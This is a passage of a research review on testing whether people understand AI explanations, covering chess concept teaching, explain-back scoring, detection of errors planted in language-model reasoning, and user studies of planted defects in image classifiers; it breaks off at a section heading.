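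On new puzzles for the concept, this player's score rose from none of four to two of four. Someone with a steady 25% chance of solving each puzzle would get at least two of four right about a quarter of the time. The reasons the player gave for those two answers would be more informative than the score, but the researchers have withheld individual solutions to protect the players' privacy.

### Follow-ups in chess, Go and a simpler task

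No larger version of the grandmaster experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few studies have tried to use the knowledge in superhuman game programs to teach people.

The best evidence from a larger group comes from a much simpler task. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* found that a machine's strategy could persist for several generations of players after the machine was gone. The paper cites the chess study as a case of grandmasters applying an AI system's concepts, but its own experiment better supports that kind of claim. The researchers randomly assigned 1,155 people to groups with or without machine players in the first generation, and every puzzle was new. They measured points earned, agreement with the machines' moves,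 and whether people could describe the strategy in writing.

The groups with machines did better on all three measures. In each later generation of those groups, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, compared with almost nobody in most human-only groups. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the strategy. This is stronger evidence of understanding than the grandmasters' scores, because people could state the idea and not just copy the moves. But AlphaZero's concepts apparently can't be put in one sentence the way "accept early losses to reach bigger rewards" can.

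Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to put chess ideas into words. A language model writes short programs that check a position for a feature, such as a lead in material, and the method keeps the features that occur more often in winning positions. To test an explanation, they check whether its features also separate good positions from bad ones that the explanation was not based on. Some of these bad positions are near misses, which follow the recommended line for a while before a later mistake loses the advantage. An explanation such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may fit all the examples it was based on but fail to distinguish good positions from near misses.

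Fifteen titled players, none of them a grandmaster, compared the resulting explanations with ones that the same language models wrote without the method. They preferred the ones written with the method 60% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 71%, so the preference may be due to chance. They did not solve any positions afterwards, so the study can't show whether either kind of explanation taught them anything.

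*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depended on one another in professional Go games from 1980 to 2026. After AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat a top player in 2016, professionals kept more interdependent conflicts open, which brought their games closer to those of a strong Go program. But the increase had begun around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. Despite the paper's title, a trend in game records cannot show whether players learned this from AI or professional play changed for other reasons, or whether players understand the moves they have adopted.

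### A test that could settle it

In a better experiment, each grandmaster could study two concepts but take tests on four, before and after the lesson. Different players would study different pairs. This would not require many more puzzles per player. If the players had learned only AlphaZero's general style, their scores should rise about equally on all four concepts. A larger gain on the two they studied would be evidence that they had learned those concepts. Half the players should get the before and after puzzles in reverse order, in case one batch is easier.

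The test should also include near misses like Press and Golubev's. For the bishop puzzle, one could be a similar position in which provoking the pawn achieves nothing and 9.Be3 is best. A player who has merely learned to avoid natural moves would get it wrong. Any move that an independent chess program rates as highly as AlphaZero's should count as correct. The people marking the written reasons should not know which concepts a player has studied.

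The number of players needed depends on how much of the original gain was specific to the studied concepts. Suppose each player solves eight puzzles on studied concepts and eight on unstudied ones after the lesson, and scores vary only through luck on individual puzzles. If the whole 21-point gain was specific, about a dozen players would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If only half was, the study would need about 40. Not all of them would have to be world champions, because their scores on the unstudied concepts would measure how much of the gain was ordinary improvement.

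## Asking people to explain the explanation back

In the chess study, the grandmasters' written reasons were sometimes better evidence of what they had understood than their moves were. Writing an explanation can also lower people's estimate of their own understanding, because many find that they can explain less than they expected. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

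### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the steps that followed:

1. Rate how well you understand 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
2. Write a step-by-step account of how four of them work.
3. Answer a question about each that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
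4. Rate your understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies (d = 0.49). Ratings fell less for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, and for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the illusion. One proposed reason is that people who can name the parts of a device assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that it is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether one has named a capital.

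Both reasons apply to AI explanations. A list of important inputs names the parts of a decision without showing how they combine. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy answers from AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding, since people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

However, a fall in ratings is a poor measure of what someone has failed to understand. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 327 people rate their knowledge of six devices. Some then explained one device, while others copied out a description of a bedroom. The explainers' ratings fell by 0.36 points for the device they had explained and by 0.44 for the other five, while the copiers' ratings fell by 0.19. In a further experiment with more varied topics, people who had tried to explain a speedometer also felt they knew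 less about snow.

Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest in general, and their ratings of their own understanding fall somewhat even when they don't explain anything. Someone has to read a person's written explanation to find out which part of the AI explanation they misunderstood.

### Explaining a model from its SHAP scores

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people who had studied SHAP explanations. Their model estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a loan repayment. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet-like table. Red cells marked facts that raised the estimate, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by seven percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could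 also load more requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's estimate.

Forty people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 online workers took part alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

| Stage | On a call | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Study the model's estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Explore the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
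| Write 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answer eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| See the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People on a call rated their understanding significantly lower after writing out the explanation. Ratings by people working alone did not fall significantly, and the drop was about as large as the one from copying text in Meyers and colleagues' experiments. People working alone also spent less time writing (6.7 minutes compared with 10.9), so writing may expose gaps only when people make an effort, though the two groups also differed in age and education. People working alone lowered their ratings sharply only after seeing their results, and they ended up less confident than before they saw any explanation.

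Six of the prediction questions asked which of five bands the model's estimate would fall into, and two asked people to pick the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.9 right on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). People on a call averaged 2.85, and people alone averaged 2.66. Both scores are significantly better than guessing, but only by about one question. Nobody took the test without seeing SHAP scores first, so common sense about borrowers could account for some or all of that advantage.

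Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate what they learn from such explanations. The large final drop in ratings supports this. Repeated self-rating can't explain the drop, because ratings had barely changed during the prediction test. But the low prediction scores don't prove that the earlier ratings were too high, because the researchers had defined a rating of 4 as understanding the relative importance of the inputs. Someone could know that credit history matters most and still put an estimate of 68% in the wrong band.

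The study used written accounts to prompt reflection and reports no scores for them. Those accounts could have shown what people got wrong. Some participants who thought aloud made up a rule, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk," from a few striking cases and missed the effect of another fact about the same applicants.

### Running and scoring an explain-back

Explain-back has roots in teachback, a method the British cybernetician Gordon Pask used in the 1970s. He had learners teach a topic back to the experimenter, and he counted them as understanding it only if they could explain how and why as well as state the facts.

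In medicine, teach-back catches misunderstandings before a patient goes home. A nurse might say, "I want to be sure I explained this clearly. How will you take these tablets?" If the answer is wrong, the nurse explains it differently and asks again. *Closing the Loop* (Schillinger et al., 2003) recorded visits by 74 patients with diabetes who had difficulty with health information. Doctors checked recall or understanding for only 15 of 124 new concepts. Patients whose doctors checked were more likely to have well-controlled blood sugar, but those doctors may also have been better in other ways, so the study can't show that checking helped.

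Researchers who adopt this method should score each person's first answer, because after several rounds of correction nearly everyone will give a good one, including people who understood nothing from the original explanation.

The marker should give credit for each causal link in the scoring key and record omissions separately from misconceptions. A person who forgets to mention missed payments may only need a reminder, but one who thinks a high income makes up for them has learned a different rule.

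Suppose two people read the toy loan rule and explain it to a new colleague. Reader A writes, "Applicants qualify provided that their earnings are no less than triple their annual repayments, unless they have failed to make a payment within the preceding twelve months." Reader B writes, "You times what they pay back in a year by three and they got to earn that or more. And they cant of missed one."

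The tester then asks about Fay, who earns 90,000, repays 10,000 a year and missed a payment five months ago. Reader A answers, "Approved. Her earnings are nine times her repayments, so she can easily afford it." Reader B answers, "No. She earns loads but she missed one and money dont fix that."

| Item in the key | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| The system compares income with yearly repayments | 1 | 1 |
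| Income must be at least three times repayments | 1 | 1 |
| A missed payment in the past year leads to refusal | 1 | ½ |
| This is so whatever the income | 0 | 0 |
| **Score for the account** | **3 of 4** | **2½ of 4** |
| Correct decision about Fay | 0 | 1 |
| Correct reason | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3 of 6** | **4½ of 6** |

Reader A follows the bank's sentence clause by clause and replaces most of the words. Scored on the account alone, A does better than B, but A's answer to the question about Fay reveals a misconception that nobody could have found in the account. Reader B loses half a point for leaving out "in the past year". Asking B about a second applicant, who missed a payment two years ago, would show whether B knew about the time limit and just didn't mention it.

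Markers can disagree about half points. A common measure of how closely two of them agree is weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weights count each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a four-level scale, marks one level apart count 1/9 as much as marks at opposite ends. A kappa of 0.70 means the markers' weighted disagreement was 30% of what chance would produce.

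### Explaining back in a calculus course

In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used written explanations both to teach calculus and to test it. They recruited people online and randomly assigned them to three groups, and 92 people finished. Everyone practised for 60 minutes. After each correct solution, one group wrote an explanation and got feedback from a language model, another chose an explanation from three options, and a control group went straight to the next problem.

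The final test included transfer problems about whether a function was differentiable at a point, meaning it has a single well-defined slope there. Two of them gave incomplete information about the slope, so the correct answer was "not enough information". People chose an answer and explained it in writing, and a language model scored each explanation 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1.

On these two problems, the explanations of people who had practised writing scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the control group's (d = 0.44, p = .030). This is as if about two-thirds of the group had moved up one level on one of their two answers. The other comparisons with the control group were not significant:

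| Outcome | Advantage of the writing group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, not enough information | +11.9 points | .030 |
| Explanations, enough information | +6.3 points | .093 |
| All transfer explanations | +7.3 points | .057 |
| Choice of answer, not enough information | +9.3 points | .183 |
| Ordinary problems | +0.8 points | .842 |

The one significant result would no longer be significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The reported statistics are also slightly inconsistent, since a t-value of 2.06 in a study of this size gives a p-value of about .04. Choosing explanations from a list had no significant effect, but its estimated benefit on the same two problems was 4.7 points. The paper doesn't test whether writing explanations was better than choosing them.

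The scoring may also have favored the writing group, which had spent an hour revising explanations for a language model that graded them on the same four levels. These participants may have learned how to earn a high score, such as by naming every condition, without understanding more calculus than the control group. That would fit the weaker results for choosing the right answer.

The writing group did about as well as the control group on ordinary problems, even though it had practised far fewer of them, 17 on average compared with 59. Explaining may have taught them as much per hour as extra practice taught the others. But everyone started at about 75%, which limited how far any group could pull ahead.

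### Explaining back to a chatbot

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested four versions of a chatbot on 85 participants, most of them students. The ordinary version just answered questions. The explain-back version ended its answers by asking users what they had understood, then corrected their replies. The third version offered counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints instead of solutions. Each person used one version to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded with a marking scheme.

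On the concept task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Users of the explain-back version rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the explain-back group as the best calibrated, meaning their confidence most closely matched their performance.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the paper reports no separate test of the difference in self-ratings, and a rating of 4.65 isn't a prediction of a particular score. To measure calibration, the researchers could have asked people how many marks they expected to get.

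The scores themselves are also uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, the explain-back group did not do significantly better than the ordinary group on either task, although the estimated differences were fairly large:

| Version | Concept task | Puzzle task |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-back | d = 0.74 (p = .073) | d = 0.70 (p = .097) |
| Counterarguments | d = 0.32 (p = .970) | d = 0.74 (p = .080) |
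| Hints | d = 0.56 (p = .254) | d = 1.14 (p = .002) |

Only the version that gave hints on the puzzle clearly outperformed the ordinary chatbot. Explain-back may well have helped too, but with about 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The three special versions also gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes, any of which could have contributed to their results. Some users of the explain-back version didn't realise that the closing question was meant for them, so they may not have done the exercise.

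### How the test can go wrong

The easiest way to pass an explain-back is to repeat the source. In the calculus course, people who failed twice at an explanation saw a model answer, and in the paper's illustration the next attempt repeats the model answer's opening almost word for word. One user of the explain-back chatbot described scrolling up to look at the AI's answer. Testers can hide the explanation first, but the task then partly tests memory. A new case such as Fay's works better, because people can't answer it by copying or remembering the explanation's wording.

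Explain-back also favours people who write well. A marker may give a polished answer the benefit of the doubt and take poor grammar as a sign of confusion. Marking all the answers for one causal link before moving on to the next helps, as does telling markers to ignore style. People who find writing difficult could explain aloud or with a drawing. Researchers could also have everyone explain something unrelated beforehand, then adjust the explain-back scores for how well each person did on that task.

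People may also work out the explanation while writing it down. This helps them, but any later test then measures the combined effect of the AI explanation and the writing. If a study also includes prediction questions, they should come before the writing. When the order can't change, a random half of the participants can skip the writing, and the difference in test scores between the halves will show how much people learned from writing.

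In an unsupervised online study, participants can have a chatbot write their explanations. Chromik and colleagues excluded one person whose text was so poor that a bot had probably written it, but current chatbots write better explanations than most people do. Using a chatbot is harder in a live conversation, especially if the tester asks about the person's own words. For example, Reader B wrote that money doesn't fix a missed payment, so a tester could ask what would fix it.

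Automatic graders make it practical to score thousands of explanations, and by kappa, the usual measure of agreement, they can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In the calculus study, two people marked 160 explanations from a pilot, and the kappa between them was 0.70. The language model's kappa was 0.68 with one person, 0.66 with the other, and 0.78 with their final joint marks.

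But good average agreement doesn't rule out a bias towards one group. If the grader gave the writing group's explanations an extra 0.05 for their style, that alone would account for five of the 11.9 points. The check on the pilot sample could not reveal such a bias because it didn't compare the grader's errors between the trial's groups. Researchers should have people mark a sample from every group without knowing which group each answer came from. They can also test the grader on answers with known faults, such as a fluent account with the exception reversed, and write a separate marking key for each question. Chen and colleagues used one general scale for every question and recommend more specific ones for future work.

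## Finding errors planted in an AI's reasoning

Scores on a planted-error test depend less on writing skill than explain-back scores do. Researchers know where each mistake is, so they can mark answers without judging the writing.

### The contradiction method in reading research

In 1977 the psychologist Ellen Markman gave young schoolchildren instructions for a card game in which players look to see who has "the special card". The instructions left out which card was special. The youngest children often noticed the gap only when they tried to play. In 1979 she used essays that contradicted themselves. In one, fish can't see at the bottom of the ocean because there is no light, but some fish there recognise their food by its colour. Even twelve-year-olds thought many of these essays made sense.

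Missing a contradiction is worse if the reader is also confident. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, told readers to search short texts for contradictions between neighbouring sentences. Some readers missed the contradiction and still rated their comprehension as high, which is the illusion in the title. This happened more often when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text than at the end of a single paragraph. One possible reason for the misplaced confidence, given in the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), is that people infer their feeling of comprehension rather than reading it directly from what they know.

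Designers of AI explanations often rely on how users feel about them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) breaks a language model's reasoning into steps that people can check one by one, and reports that users rated this more useful and easier to use. Such ratings can't show whether users would notice a wrong step.

### Four displays of the same mistakes

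In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find errors planted in an AI's reasoning. They had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school maths problems. In one problem, a bathroom is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and the task is to find its area in square feet. The correct solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, which gives 50 square feet. A planted unit error might convert 60 inches to 6 feet.

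The researchers took the errors from an existing dataset that marks which step in each solution is wrong. The dataset has nine types of error, including miscalculations, values miscopied from the problem, missing steps and steps that contradict earlier ones. A language model then formatted each solution for four displays, and each participant used one of them. The three interactive displays also showed the problem alongside the solution, with a summary of its key numbers and a separate colour for each quantity.

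| Display | How the steps appeared | Judged correctly | Named the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | All at once, in ordinary prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | One at a time, with forward and back buttons | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | As lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | As boxes for quantities, joined by lines for operations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

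All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on accuracy and location, and did not differ significantly from one another. No two displays differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test statistic (H = 13.12) for all three measures, so at least two of those figures are probably copying errors.

A bigger problem is that each participant saw nine wrong solutions and only one correct one. Someone who marked everything "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions, and they didn't want to tire people. They could have shown each person five of the nine types and five correct solutions. Each display has only about 31 judgements of correct solutions. If people wrongly rejected 30% of them, the margin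 of error would be about 16 percentage points either way.

### Why caught errors are not enough

Suppose two people each check 20 wrong steps and 20 sound ones:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged (hits) | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) |
| Sound steps flagged (false alarms) | 6 (30%) | 11 (55%) |

Reader B catches three more errors but also objects to five more sound steps. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell wrong steps from sound ones and how readily they object. It assumes that every step seems more or less suspicious, that wrong steps seem more suspicious on average, and that a reader flags whatever passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

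d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0. For the two readers:

- A: d′ = 0.524 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.05
- B: d′ = 1.036 − 0.126 ≈ 0.91

Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. B has a lower threshold for flagging a step and so catches more errors, but discriminates slightly less well. With only 40 steps each, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.4, so the test can't show that A is better. But B's extra catches are no reason to think B understood more. If someone flags every wrong step, the z-score of their hit rate is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

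If A and B took Zhou and colleagues' test and flagged whole solutions at the same rates, A would judge 70% correctly and B 81%. That 11-point gap is nearly as large as the 12-point gap between plain text and the graph, so the interactive displays could have raised accuracy by making people more suspicious. Suspicion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because people with the graph also identified the step containing the error 19 points more often than people with plain text. Solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who objected at random would rarely pick the right one.

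### Six versions of one solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) included enough sound solutions to measure false alarms. They took problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in six formats, such as ordinary steps, a plan followed by a solution, a series of sub-questions, and an answer with little or no reasoning. They then planted one false calculation or premise in some of the solutions. For the error-finding task, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without.

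The published counts, added up across formats, show how much depends on what a test asks for:

| Outcome | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| All | 173 |
| Flagged | 163 (94%) |
| Flagged at the right step | 109 (63%) |
| Right step and right type of error | 43 (25%) |

People also flagged 32 of 227 sound solutions (14%), which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Lim and colleagues counted the answer "I cannot determine" as a flag, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that the person thought the solution was wrong. The last row may underestimate how well people could identify the type of error, because they chose it from a list with overlapping options. None of the 12 people who located an error in a plan-first solution chose the right type, so the labels may have confused them.

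Lim and colleagues conclude that ordinary steps help people most, although more participants preferred the plan-first format. The evidence that ordinary steps help people locate an error is fairly good. Of those who pointed to a step, 21 of 22 chose the right one with ordinary steps, compared with 12 of 21 with a plan (p ≈ .004 by Fisher's exact test, uncorrected for comparing six formats). The evidence that ordinary steps reduce false alarms is weak. They had the lowest count, 2 of 26, and sub-questions had the highest rate, 5 of 24, but this difference could easily be chance (p ≈ .24).

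People flagged 25 of 26 errors when shown only the answer, so they can't have relied on following the reasoning. They may have solved the problem themselves. They could also compare versions, because they saw the same problem six times and every unaltered version reached the correct answer.

### Mistakes that models made themselves

Zhou's and Lim's teams planted their errors. Two other studies from 2026 used answers that models had really got wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high school graduates and gave them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so that few could work out the answers. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, of which four were right. Treating the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit gives these results:

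| What people saw | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 46% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's full reasoning were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments for and against. Both groups had an accuracy of 60.4% and about the same d′, which measures that ability, but those who saw the full reasoning were readier to accept both right and wrong answers. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The conclusion confuses how much people rely on an AI with how well they decide, a mistake Jakubik,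 Vössing and colleagues warn against.

The paper also states that reasoning traces increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was lower with the full reasoning (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%). None of these differences is reliable, because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, which gives a difference between two d′ values a margin of error of about ±0.5.

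People accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer, and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%), a pattern that resembles Glenberg and colleagues' illusion of knowing.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a harder standard, which they call error recovery. To meet it, a person had to reject the AI's wrong answer and choose the right one. They selected problems so that the AI was right on six of every ten, and did not alter its answers.

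In one experiment, 80 people solved visual puzzles with one of four kinds of AI help, and another 20 worked alone. Those who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option recovered from 37.5%. Recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of help (p = .055). It also depends on being able to solve the puzzle, and people working alone solved only 24.6%. Some of those who failed to recover may have distrusted the AI but had no better answer.

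In another experiment, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. People who saw the language model's explanations recovered from 47.5% of errors, the highest rate of any condition, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues report the difference between conditions as highly significant (p < .001), but the paper gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy, where the groups differed much more. A rough chi-square test on the counts implied by the recovery percentages gives p ≈ .07.

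The explanations also differed between the two experiments. The researchers asked the model to explain the best choice for the puzzles but to comment on every choice for the LSAT, which gave readers some information they could use to reject its answer. Explanations don't always help with such questions. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve LSAT-style problems, and those who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning did about as well as those who saw only its answer.

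### What finding an error proves

A person can find an error without understanding the explanation. Palod and colleagues asked people beforehand whether they knew how to solve each problem. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged 47% correctly, about what guessing would produce. Zhou and colleagues' undergraduates could probably solve most of the school problems, so many may have worked out the answer and then looked for the step where the solution went wrong. Others could have checked each calculation without understanding its purpose.

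A group that sees only the answer shows how many errors people can detect without the reasoning. Researchers can also plant some errors that leave the final answer correct, such as a false reason for a valid step, because people cannot find these just by solving the problem.

Asking people to look for errors also changes how they read. In the apartment-price experiments, a notice about an odd layout made people correct the model's price more. All the participants in Zhou's, Lim's and Palod's studies knew they were judging correctness, and those in Zhou's study had good reason to expect another wrong solution after seeing several in a row. Their scores are evidence of what people can find when they search, which is probably more than they would notice while using a chatbot for homework. To measure unprompted checking, researchers could first ask people to use the explanation for another task,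 record any objections, and only then ask whether it contains a mistake.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When researchers alter one step of a correct solution, the altered step may clash with the text around it. But if a model misreads a problem at the start, the misreading can carry through every later step, so that no single step looks wrong. The d′ of about 2.6 in Lim and colleagues' study is far above the highest value in Palod and colleagues' study, 0.57, but Lim and colleagues' problems were also much easier for their participants. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would give similar people the same problems, some with planted errors and others with a model's own errors. Defects in the AI system itself, rather than in its explanation, need a different kind of test.

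### Asking for the step, the reason and the repair

A better test asks people where the error is, why it is an error and what should replace it. Suppose people have learned the toy loan rule and then read this explanation of a decision about Gita:

1. Gita repays 18,000 a year.
2. Three times 18,000 is 54,000.
3. She earns 60,000, so her income is high enough.
4. She missed a payment five months ago, but her income makes up for it.
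5. The system therefore approves her.

Every sum is right, so checking the arithmetic won't help.

| Question | Good answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything wrong? | Yes | "Probably" |
| Which step goes wrong first? | Step 4 | Step 2, "54,000 seems a lot" |
| Why is it wrong? | A missed payment in the past year means refusal, whatever the income | "60,000 isn't enough to make up for it" |
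| What should the explanation conclude? | The system refuses her | "She needs to earn more" |

The weak answer to the third question is the most useful to a tester. Someone who gives it may well have picked step 4 and earned full marks for location, but believes a large enough income cancels a missed payment. Testers should score each answer separately, because a failed repair can have other causes, as in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles.

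About half of the explanations should be sound, and some of these should closely resemble the wrong ones. In a sound version of Gita's case, step 4 could read: "She missed a payment fourteen months ago, but the rule counts only the past year." A person who objects to any mention of a missed payment will flag this version too.

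## Finding defects planted in a model

A completely accurate explanation can describe a bad model. Suppose the bank's software marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and a feature attribution for an applicant called Hugo gives 0.5 for income, 0.2 for repayments and −0.4 for postcode. This explanation has no false step, unlike the one for Gita's decision. The reader has to know what the numbers mean, notice the postcode, and conclude that the software is faulty because Hugo's address shouldn't count against him.

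To test whether people can do this, researchers damage a model or its training data on purpose. Common defects include:

- **Mislabelled training data.** Some or all of the examples carry the wrong answer, such as photographs of beagles labelled "pug".
- **A misleading cue**, or spurious correlation. Something irrelevant goes with the right answer in the training data, such as snow behind every dog of one breed. The model learns the cue and fails without it.
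- **A biased feature.** The model uses an attribute such as sex or race that should not affect the decision.
- **Corrupted data.** For example, someone has filled in missing ages with a made-up figure.

The best-known studies date from 2020 to 2022. The models and tools they tested are now mostly of historical interest, but newer studies face the same design problems.

### Judging dog classifiers

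In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Participants saw pictures of four dogs at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

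People firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, a model whose final layer the researchers had reset, and a sound model that had to classify dog breeds it had never seen. But they did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which anyone who knows the breeds can see without a heatmap.

A fourth defect was a better test of the explanations. In this model's training photographs, each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a road for pugs. Participants saw the model's predictions for pictures with the same backgrounds, so it would usually have named the right breed. The average ratings were:

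| Model | Gradient heatmap | SmoothGrad heatmap | Integrated Gradients heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People rated the defective model much lower than the sound one with the first two types of heatmap, but about the same with Integrated Gradients. If the study had tested only the defective model, its rating of 3.05 with Integrated Gradients might have looked like healthy doubt, but people doubted the sound model about as much.

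For all three types, most people said the heatmap for the defective model did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some recommended selling the model anyway. The study had no group without heatmaps, and the replaced backgrounds may have looked odd enough to lower the ratings by themselves.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a group without explanations and told only some participants that the model might rely on a misleading cue. The 200 participants ranged from machine learning researchers to people with no knowledge of the field. They again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5, with these median ratings:

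| What people saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: defective model | Told: sound model | Told: defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that measures how much a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the model's output. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept scores worked, and only for people who had been warned.

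The medians suggest a slightly different reading. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the defective model by a point relative to the sound one, whether or not people had a warning. Among people who saw concept scores, the warning lowered the median ratings of both models by a point, so it may have made them more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

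Some explanations don't contain the information people need. TCAV tests only the concepts a user chooses, so a cue that nobody has thought of won't appear in its scores. Heatmaps can highlight cues that a model doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on every image from one age group. They compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The defective model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, but a sound model's heatmaps for the same tagged images scored 0.46 to 0.61. When the cue was a blurred background, even the defective model's heatmaps scored no more than 0.21.

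Recent work suggests that heatmaps can still highlight features a model doesn't use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs using three sets of images. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and the third had no watermarks. Only models trained on the first set learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog, yet five heatmap methods highlighted it for all three kinds of model. Whether an image had a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while the model's training explained at most 3%.

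Clark and colleagues did not test people, but their result affects how to score them. Someone who rejects a model because the heatmap highlights a watermark has read the heatmap sensibly, but would reject a sound model for the same reason. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing methods.

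### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

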